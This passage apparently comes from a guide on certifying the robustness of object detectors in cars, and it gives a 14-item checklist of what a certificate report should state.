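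Certificates are useful for testing a detector before its release, but a security claim also requires showing that real attackers would stay within the perturbation set. That is hard to show for a car's detector, since an attacker could put a sticker on a road sign or shine a light into the camera. A certificate against faint pixel noise would not cover either attack.

### Checklist for the report of a certificate

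An assessor should expect the report to include:

1. The exact property, with its IoU threshold. It should be clear whether the property covers one object or all of them, and whether it compares the output with the ground truth or with the clean output.
2. The point in the process where the property applies: the candidate boxes, or the final list after the score threshold and NMS.
3. The perturbation set, with the image size and the range of pixel values, so that readers can convert the radius.
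4. Whether the guarantee covers every perturbation or a share of random ones. For a share, the report should give the noise distribution.
5. The exact detector, including its weights, input resolution, thresholds and number format. If the certificate applies to a smoothed or simplified version, the car must run that version.
6. How the researchers chose the test images, and which ones they left out.
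7. Precision and recall on clean images, with the number of objects that the detector missed before any perturbation.
8. Separate counts of certified cases, counterexamples and undecided cases, with the time limit. All percentages should also be given as a share of all annotated objects.
9. The chance of error for methods that use sampling, both for a single certificate and for the whole test set.
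10. The results of a strong attack within the same perturbation set. For a worst-case certificate, even one successful attack on a certified case needs an explanation.
11. The name and version of the verifier and its main libraries, with the results of soundness tests.
12. Results for several training seeds, if the report claims that one design is more robust than another.
13. The evidence for everything outside the certificate, including weather, occlusion, errors that last over several frames, and the longest time the detector can take to respond.
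14. The changes that make the certificate invalid, such as retraining the network, adjusting a threshold or moving to a different processor.
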